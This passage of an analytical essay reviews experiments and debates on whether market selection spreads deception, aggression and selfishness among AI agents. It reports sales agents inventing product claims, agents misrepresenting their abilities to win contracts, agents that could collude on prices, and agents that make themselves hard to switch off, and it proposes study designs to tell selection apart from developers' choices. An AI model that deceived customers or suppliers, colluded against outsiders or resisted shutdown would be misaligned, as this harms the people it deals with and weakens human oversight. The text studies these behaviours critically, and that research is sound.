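The sales results suggest that the misconduct mostly didn't help the models win, which matters for the claim about market selection. Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, but its win rate hardly changed. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points with text feedback, while its share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, this would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing.

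Deception may have mattered more on social media. The share of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose by 3.1 percentage points and its win rate rose by 7.5 points, so by the same calculation, invented figures could explain up to two-fifths of the gain.

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and misconduct in eight of ten cases. But for each model and type of misconduct, they compare only three versions, one untrained and two trained. If both trained versions won more often and misbehaved more often than the untrained one, the correlation will usually be high, whatever the cause.

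The training process itself could be one cause. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) found that models became less truthful after training on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Training on the same amount of text from Reddit had a similar effect, so the decline seems to be a general result of training on social media posts. El and Zou's models learned from their own messages instead, but the researchers could run a similar comparison by training one copy of a model on the winning pitches and another on pitches picked at random. If misrepresentation rose equally in both, the customers' choices would not be the reason.

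El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described by age, sex, income, education level and urban or rural home, but without biographies. On average, win rates rose by about as much as before or more, but misconduct fell in seven of the 20 comparisons, up from two with the first audience. Qwen's sales results changed most. With text feedback, its win rate now rose by 7.8 points, while misrepresentation barely increased, from 1.17 to 1.23 per cent.

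### The test with human customers

El and Zou also checked whether the training worked on people. They showed participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, very close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation.

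The result is good evidence that training with simulated customers can teach a model to persuade real ones, at least for this model and task. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent even though they came from only 38 people.

It is also weak evidence on whether people reward deception. At the trained model's rate of 2.6 per cent, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading. Nobody bought anything, so nobody could discover that a product differed from its pitch, such as a watch case made of the wrong material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalise invented claims.

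They add that simulated customers may become more realistic if people increasingly leave their shopping to AI agents. That depends on how the buying agents work. An agent that reads only the seller's description could be fooled as the customers in this experiment were, while one that checks reviews, returns and the manufacturer's specifications would be harder to mislead.

The method is cheap enough for ordinary sellers to use. Each training run took one or two hours on a single high-end chip, and sellers can train an open model without its developer's permission. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI blocked the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

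### Copying the instructions of profitable agents

A market can also change agents without retraining any model, because owners can copy the instructions of agents that do well. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with groups of 20 agents, which all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents tried to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

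An agent started with 1,000 credits and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer incurred a fine of 500 credits. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid one credit for every token it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the researchers replaced it in two steps:

1. They picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random.
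2. They had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent with 1,000 credits.

Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts knew the rules of the market, so no agent could plan to exploit them. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without selection, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. They ran each version ten times:

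| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy seems to have risen even in the control, which had no selection. That rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market with fines. Claude may tend to write more careful prompts when asked to vary them. Anyone who looked only at the market with fines would probably have overestimated the effect of selection.

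In the market that charged for tokens, a typical early agent lost about 209 credits a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents with terse instructions lasted longer and left more copies. One late prompt contained the line "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

Wrong answers spread in that market even though nothing rewarded them, because writing less saved money and agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Inaccuracy therefore spread without meeting Hendrycks's condition that a trait must itself help to cause success. An aggressive or restrained trait could spread in the same way without earning its owner anything, which complicates the search for evidence about aggression.

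Pilgrim and colleagues compare these cheap, unhelpful agents to Hendrycks's selfish ones. But the agents didn't deceive anyone, and the market kept paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten. Customers who checked the answers would have stopped paying, so the result applies best to work that buyers can't or don't check.

Pilgrim and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Ying and colleagues that tested deception more directly. Its agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their performance. They began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Unlike the arithmetic agents, they could work out that lying helped them win and choose to do it. The study therefore shows that agents can learn deception from success, but not that blind copying would produce it.

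Models can be dishonest before any selection takes place, so these experiments need to measure how often agents lie at the start as well as at the end. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between agents running competing businesses, in a simulation that did nothing to provoke bad behaviour. A classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. The rate fell as the simulation went on.

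### Aggressive and cooperative strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, studied which of several strategies would take over a population playing the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

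GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o then turned into code. An aggressive strategy in this game tries to exploit the other player, but it can't lie because the players never communicate.

The copying rule, known as a Moran process, has three steps:

1. Twelve agents, each of one type, play 1,000 rounds against every other agent. An agent draws a random strategy of its type for each match.
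2. The program picks one agent to copy, with a probability proportional to its total score, and removes one agent at random.
3. This repeats until all 12 agents are of the same type.

If the types were equally good, each would take over in proportion to its starting numbers, so four aggressive agents out of 12 would take over in a third of the runs.

The scores of GPT-4o's strategies show why the starting mix matters. Per round, an aggressive agent averaged 1.81 points against another aggressive one, 2.09 against a cooperative one and 2.26 against a neutral one. A cooperative agent averaged 1.55, 3.00 and 2.99 against the same three types. With four agents of each type, the sums over all 11 opponents are

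aggressive: 3 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.09 + 4 × 2.26 = 22.8

cooperative: 4 × 1.55 + 3 × 3.00 + 4 × 2.99 = 27.2

The cooperative agents therefore leave more copies. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other type, the sums become

aggressive: 7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26 = 21.4

cooperative: 8 × 1.55 + 1 × 3.00 + 2 × 2.99 = 21.4

Cooperative agents lose their advantage when aggressive agents start in the majority, because each cooperative agent then meets too few others like itself. In the simulations, aggressive agents took over in 14 per cent of the runs that started with equal numbers, well below the 33 per cent expected from chance. When they started with a majority, they took over in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly the 67 per cent expected.

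An aggressive agent still beat each cooperative opponent it met, by 2.09 to 1.55. An owner who judged an agent by whether it beat its opponent would choose the aggressive one, even though cooperative agents earned more in a balanced population.

### How the result changes with the model and with mistakes

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggressive agents took over, for these models and for the two older ones that Willis and colleagues tested. "Refined" means that the model criticised and rewrote its strategies before the game. With "mistakes", each move had a 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the agent intended.

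| Model and strategies | Equal start | Equal start, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected by chance* | *33* | *33* | *67* | *67* |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, refined | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refined | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, refined | 4 | 25 | 28 | 60 |
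| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 23 | 29 | 59 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, refined | 21 | 36 | 56 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, refined | 27 | 32 | 62 | 66 |

Without mistakes, aggressive agents did worse than chance in every row, even when they started with a majority. Mistakes removed most of this disadvantage. Many of the cooperative strategies copy the opponent's last move, so an accidental defection can set off a series of retaliations. Willis and colleagues add that mistakes can hide aggression, because an agent can't tell whether its opponent meant to defect. The same problem arises in real markets when a late delivery could be accidental or deliberate.

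But mistakes rarely gave aggressive agents a large advantage. The highest figure in either study was 77 per cent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with an aggressive majority, mistakes, and instructions that described the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation.

Willis and colleagues found that refinement helped aggressive agents in most cases, partly by making them cooperate more. When refined "aggressive" agents from Claude Sonnet 4.6 played one another, they averaged 2.43 points a round, closer to the 3 points for constant cooperation than to the 1 point for constant defection. A population made up entirely of agents labelled aggressive can therefore still be fairly peaceful. This makes the advantage from refinement less worrying, even though developers routinely have models review their own work.

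Differences between developers are harder to interpret. In the newer study, each developer's model also turned its own strategies into code, so an apparently aggressive model may just have made programming errors. The two Gemini models also differed a lot from each other. Each model wrote only one set of strategies, and a new set might behave differently even though the copying process was repeated hundreds of times. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports a total of 4,800 runs, which is inconsistent with 500 runs in each of 48 conditions (24,000 runs).

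### Why larger groups favour selfish agents

A cooperative agent in a two-player game can punish a defector by defecting in return. This is much harder in a large group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small recent models write selfish and collective strategies for games with up to 256 players. In one of these, the public goods game, each player either contributes to a common fund or keeps its contribution. A player's score in a round is

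2c/n + k

where c is the number of contributors, n is the size of the group, and k is 1 for a player who keeps its contribution and 0 for one who contributes. If everyone contributes, everyone gets 2, and if nobody does, everyone gets 1. But a player's own contribution returns only 2/n to that player. In a group of four, contributing costs 1 and returns 0.5. In a group of 64, it returns about 0.03.

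To study copying, the researchers simulated 512 users whose assistants played in groups of four or 64. After each generation, a user i compared scores with a randomly chosen user j and copied that user's model and type of instruction with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

where π is a user's score on a scale from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and one whose score is 0.2 higher about 55 per cent of the time. Each step favours the more successful user only slightly, but the effect accumulates over many generations.

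In the larger groups, selfish instructions came to dominate, and the players as a whole did badly. The agents were anonymous and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. They could stop contributing, but that would hurt the remaining contributors as much as the free riders. Willis and colleagues compare this to many AI assistants overloading a shared online service. Each user gains a little from an assistant that takes more than its share, but the service slows down for everyone. No agent has to lie for this to happen, and it is one of the clearest cases in which copying success spreads behaviour that harms outsiders.

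### Reputation and punishment over ten generations

Agents may do better if they can see how others have behaved. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested this with the Donor Game. In each round, one agent can give some of its resources to another, which receives double the amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to repay it. But the donor sees what the recipient gave the last time it was a donor, what the recipient's partner in that round had given before, and so on for up to three rounds. A generous agent can therefore earn a reputation that encourages others to give to it.

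Each generation had 12 agents, all using the same model. After 12 rounds, the six with the most resources survived. Six new agents then saw the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote a modified strategy for itself. The researchers ran this ten-generation experiment five times with each of three models, all of which were old by 2026.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably became more generous on average. In one example, its opening donation rose from 40 per cent of its resources in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth. GPT-4o's opening donation fell from 20 to 6 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall.

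Even Claude's success depended on how the first generation behaved. All five runs used the same model and the same copying rule, but cooperation grew in three and failed in two. The first agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average in the runs where it grew, and 44 and 47 per cent in the runs where it failed. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

In a second version, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's:

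| Model | Encounters with punishment | Change in average resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Large increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Large decrease |

The Gemini agents punished so often that they made one another poorer. The Claude agents rarely punished, so the benefit of having the option may have come from the threat of punishment, or it may have been chance. Cooperation among the Claude agents increased less when donors could see only one previous round instead of three.

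Vallinder and Hughes did not run a control without selection. They found that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Part of the change may therefore come from how each model tends to rewrite strategies, as may also be true of the arithmetic prompts. The three models also never competed with one another, so the experiment can't show whether generous Claude agents would survive among stingier ones.

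Generosity between agents can harm people outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes point out that we wouldn't want agents from different firms to cooperate on prices. Two competing petrol stations, for example, face a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma in which "cooperating" means keeping prices high and "defecting" means undercutting the other station. If agents set those prices, the ones that spread most successfully in a balanced population would cost drivers the most. None of these copying games includes a customer outside the group, so none measures that cost.

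## Telling market selection from developers' intentions

In the copying experiments, researchers set the rule that decided which agents spread. In a real market, customers influence which agents spread, and developers change the agents between versions. Suppose a developer's new model deceives people less often than its last one. Customers may have moved away from deceptive models. The developer may have trained the deception out because its staff thought it was wrong, whatever customers wanted. Or the developer may have trained it out because customers complained, in which case the market caused the change through the developer's decision.

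These explanations lead to different forecasts. If customers reward honesty, honest agents should keep spreading even when developers pay little attention to honesty. If developers are removing a trait that customers reward, the trait could return as soon as developers stop.

### Price's equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate the two influences. Hendrycks uses his equation to justify the three conditions for natural selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it. In simpler notation than Gardner's, it is

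Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

For deception, z is the share of tasks in which an agent deceives someone, and z̄ is the average across agents, weighted by market share. An agent's w is its growth divided by the market's average growth, so agents that gain share have a w above 1. Δz is the change in deception rate from an agent to its next version.

In words, the change in average deception is the sum of two parts:

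- **Selection**, Cov(w, z), is the covariance between growth and deception. It is positive if the more deceptive agents grew faster.
- **Transmission**, E(w Δz), is the average change that developers made while producing the next versions, with faster-growing agents counting for more.

The equation follows from these definitions. After one round, the new average is E(w(z + Δz)), because each agent's share has changed by a factor of w and its deception rate by Δz. Subtracting the old average leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). The first two terms equal the covariance of w and z because w averages 1. The equation is therefore always true and can't be used to predict anything. It only splits the change in the average into two parts, as a shop might split a rise in revenue into higher prices and more sales.

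### A worked example

Agents A and B each start with half of a market. B deceives more often and grows faster, and then both developers halve their agents' deception rates:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception at the start | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Growth factor | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Relative growth, w | 0.909 | 1.091 | 1 |
| Market share after growth | 45.5% | 54.5% | – |
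| Average deception after growth | 10% | 30% | 20.9% |
| Deception after developers halve it | 5% | 15% | 10.5% |

The two parts of the change, in percentage points, are

Cov(w, z) = ½(0.909 × 10 + 1.091 × 30) − 20 ≈ +0.9

E(w Δz) = ½(0.909 × (−5) + 1.091 × (−15)) ≈ −10.5

The more deceptive agent, B, gained customers, which by itself would have raised average deception. The average instead fell from 20 to 10.5 per cent because the developers' changes had an opposite effect more than ten times as large. Someone who saw only that fall might wrongly conclude that customers had punished deception. If the developers had left both agents alone and growth had continued at the same rates, B would have held about 86 per cent of the market after ten rounds, and average deception would have reached 27 per cent.

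### One trend with three possible causes

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrates the same problem with songs. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. Songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation, and the graphs looked almost identical, but the causes differed. Each has an equivalent in a market where AI agents are becoming more honest:

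| Why songs became simpler | Equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Learners preferred singers with simple songs and copied them accurately | Customers prefer honest agents, and developers leave the agents' conduct alone |
| Learners picked singers at random but simplified what they heard | Customers ignore honesty, and developers train it in |
| Learners preferred singers with complex songs but forgot the difficult parts | Customers reward deception, and developers remove it faster than it spreads |

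Agents A and B match the last row. To tell the rows apart, a researcher needs to know how fast each agent grew and how its developer changed it, as well as the market average.

Even then, the equation can't show why a developer made a change. If customers complain and the developer retrains its model, the improvement counts as transmission even though customers prompted it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update would also count as transmission.

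The answer also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary of the competition. Gardner notes that any claim about selection implies a unit, such as an organism, and an arena in which the units compete. When OpenAI tested several candidate updates on users and released the most popular, that was selection among the candidates, but in the wider market it was one company producing its next version. A researcher who looks only at finished products will therefore miss any selection by users before release.

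### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks thinks the distinction between natural and deliberate selection matters little under competition, because rivals limit developers' choices. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its agents and this makes them less competitive, another can keep the trait and take its customers. On this view, he writes, nearly all industrial AI development proceeds by natural selection. He adds that people may be unable to remove a harmful trait after release because they have come to depend on the agents that have it.

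Boudry and Friederich accuse him of shifting between two definitions of natural selection. The minimal definition includes a farmer breeding sheep, and it easily covers AI development. But the evidence that natural selection produces selfish creatures comes mainly from the wild, where nobody decides which animals breed. People breeding dogs to be docile, by contrast, have often killed aggressive ones or kept them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release.

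Boudry and Friederich also compare AI with nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy even though some early critics expected competition between energy providers to erode safety. Strict regulation contributed to this, and they accept that regulators will find it harder to anticipate everything that could go wrong with AI.

They also concede that domesticated doesn't mean safe. An army that selects AI systems for lethality fully controls their reproduction. A business that selects agents for profit also controls theirs, but it may not know what else it is selecting for. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin recognised an intermediate case called unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without setting out to change the breed. Domestication can make agents docile only in the ways that their breeders notice and care about. If a café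 owner renews the contract of whichever agent buys the cheapest beans, and that agent got its discounts by lying to suppliers, she has selected for lying without knowing it.

Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to biological metaphors altogether. She argues that people have a different kind of responsibility for a system they engineer than for something that evolved. Her objection is a useful warning against treating competition as an excuse, though a developer can be fully responsible for a decision and still have made it under pressure.

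### Later replies

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with a paper on AI systems that can evolve. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers their objections to the comparison with domestication.

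One objection is that no single breeder controls open models, which many users and competitors can copy and modify. Boudry replies that thousands of separate breeders also shaped dogs and crops, and that their varied tastes pulled the breeds in different directions. This reply works well where tastes vary, but businesses share a strong preference for profit. If deceiving outsiders is profitable, many independent buyers could all push agents toward deception.

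Müller and his co-authors also argue that selection continues after a developer finishes a model. The developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry agrees that this could cause harm, but he blames the people who want those traits rather than blind evolution, as with tobacco companies that designed addictive cigarettes. This concedes a lot about what markets reward, because a supplier who loses money to a lying agent loses it whether a person or blind evolution selected the agent.

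A further objection is that farmers breed animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy they are to control, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which now far outplay every human and are no harder to control than before. But an agent with an email account and a budget has many more ways to act against someone's interests than a chess program, which can only make moves on a board, so the agent's growing ability matters more for control.

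In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) then argued that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders selected on outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, a business may never find out that its agent has misled someone, which is usually harder to notice than a dog bite.

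Boudry also doubts that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model gains nothing from a successful lie. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. But market selection can work even if the agent has no stake in the outcome. If lying wins sales, a developer may reuse the training procedure that produced the lying agent.

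Boudry's most testable claim is that AI laboratories always respond to deception by training against it, so deception seems to reduce a model's success. If he is right, the transmission part of Price's equation is negative, but the selection part could still be positive, as it was for agents A and B. Developers also can't train against deception that nobody has reported to them.

### An observation that would separate the two views

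Both sides would expect developers to remove deception that embarrasses them, but they differ more clearly about what happens when restraint reduces sales. Suppose a developer learns that an aggressive trait attracts customers, removes it anyway, and loses business to rivals that keep it. If Hendrycks is right, either the trait should return in later versions, and sooner when rivals are close behind, or the developer should lose so much business that its restraint has little influence on the market. If the restraint lasts through several versions and the developer keeps its position, domestication is the better description.

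Boudry similarly argues that for an account to be truly Darwinian, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness would have to be inherited and help cause their success.

Nobody outside the labs seems to have the records to run this test. In Andon's vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than earlier Claude models, and the later Fable 5 lied again. There is no evidence that lost sales were the reason. Rana and Singh (2026) see a related gap in policy, arguing in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

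### Other reasons an agent might grow

A positive selection term doesn't prove that deception caused growth. If agent B had grown faster only because it was cheaper, the term would still have been +0.9 points, but it would have disappeared once prices were equal. At least five things could mislead a researcher in this way:

| Confounder | How it could mislead | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new model may be both better at its job and less scrupulous | Compare agents that do equally well when both follow the rules |
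| Price | Customers may accept a deceptive agent because it is cheap | Charge the same for both, or vary price separately |
| Distribution | An agent bundled with popular office software gains users who never compared it with another | Study customers who chose between several agents |
| Lock-in | Customers may stay because leaving is expensive | Study new customers, or those whose contracts are ending |
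| Few developers | One company's good year can look like a reward for its agents' conduct | Compare versions within one company, with many customers on each |

Lock-in needs particular care because it is only sometimes a confounder. A three-year contract locks a customer in regardless of the agent's conduct. But Hendrycks expects some agents to last because they have made themselves inconvenient to switch off. If an agent stores a company's records in a form that only it can read, the lock-in is part of its aggressive behaviour. Adjusting for that lock-in would remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

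The small number of leading developers is the hardest problem to fix. With three developers, the rankings for deception and growth would match by chance one time in six. Testing a dozen models from the same three companies helps less than it might seem to, because models from one company share its brand, sales staff and reputation. Gardner gives a version of Price's equation that removes luck by using each agent's expected growth instead of its actual growth. But sales records show only actual growth, and estimating expected growth requires many independent cases.

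It can also be unclear which older model a new one descends from. Hendrycks points out that Microsoft's Edge browser uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so counting only Chrome's users would understate how far its design has spread. AI developers imitate one another too. Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's warning that if there are too many parents, there are no parents at all. Price's equation is easier to apply to open models, whose makers often name the model they started from, than to most commercial models, which are developed secretively.

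### Designs that could separate the causes

Four kinds of study could help, and most of the data they need belong to developers:

| Design | Data needed | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model pairs that differ only in restraint | Both models, with tests of their ability and conduct | Developers, or anyone who trains an open model |
| Random assignment to customers | Renewals, spending and complaints for each version, and losses to outsiders | Developers and resellers; outsiders, for losses they have noticed |
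| Staggered policy changes | The date and content of each change, and customers' behaviour before and after | Developers; payment firms such as Ramp see spending but may not know the policy |
| Records of dropped versions | Test results, sales forecasts, internal messages and minutes | Developers; courts and regulators can sometimes demand them |

To make a model pair, researchers would take two copies of one model and train the first not to deceive outsiders. They would give the second the same amount of unrelated training, so that extra training alone couldn't explain any difference between them. They would then check that both copies do equally well on tasks where lying doesn't help. The pair may fail this check if training for honesty also makes a model gullible, and the researchers would have to start again.

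A developer could randomly assign each customer one of two such versions, charge everyone the same price and record who renews. If 80 per cent of customers normally renew, it would need about 6,000 customers on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in renewal rates at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The largest developers have far more customers than that.

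It would be wrong to make an agent more deceptive for an experiment and expose suppliers to it. The developer could instead compare its existing agent with a more restrained one, so that nobody faces more deception than before. It could also tell a random half of the customers in each group how often their agent misleads outsiders. If customers left the existing agent only when told this, the study would show how much the agent's success depends on customers not knowing how it behaves.

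Randomly assigning individual customers can give the wrong answer when those customers compete with one another. One café's discount may help it take business from the café next door, which is also in the study. Similarly, pricing software raised margins at the German petrol stations only where every local station used it. In such cases, the developer should assign whole towns or industries to each version.

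Developers sometimes introduce a new rule in one place before another, which creates a natural comparison. Suppose a developer bans its agents from misleading suppliers in one country in January and in a second country in July. By June, renewals have fallen from 80 to 77 per cent in the first country and from 80 to 79 per cent in the second. The estimated effect of the rule is

(77 − 80) − (79 − 80) = −2 percentage points

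This assumes that renewals in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If the developer first introduced the rule in the country where it expected the fewest objections, the comparison will understate how much the rule reduces renewals.

These comparisons all measure how customers respond to an agent's conduct. Researchers need the developer's records to learn why it changed that conduct. The most useful cases are those where commercial and ethical reasons conflicted. If a developer dropped a popular version because it lied to outsiders, that is good evidence of design intent. If it dropped an honest version because trial customers spent less on it, market selection took place before release. For a model shelved before release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, the developer's records are the only evidence.

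A developer's written reasons for a choice can mislead, because staff may write them with lawyers or journalists in mind. Messages written before the sales figures arrived are more credible than an explanation drafted afterwards. A researcher should also check whether the developer made the same choice in other cases where it cost more money.

An experiment could test directly whether developers pass on their customers' preferences. Nettle describes two studies of music that each isolated one force. In one, the public chose among computer-generated tunes. In the other, people could alter music as they passed it on but could not choose which music spread. Researchers could similarly give 40 small teams the same open model and ask each to produce the next version. Half of the teams would see customers' ratings and renewals, and the other half would see only the results of ability and honesty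 tests. If the teams that saw the customer data produced more deceptive agents, customers would have changed the agents through the developers' decisions, even if nobody on those teams had meant to build an agent that lies.
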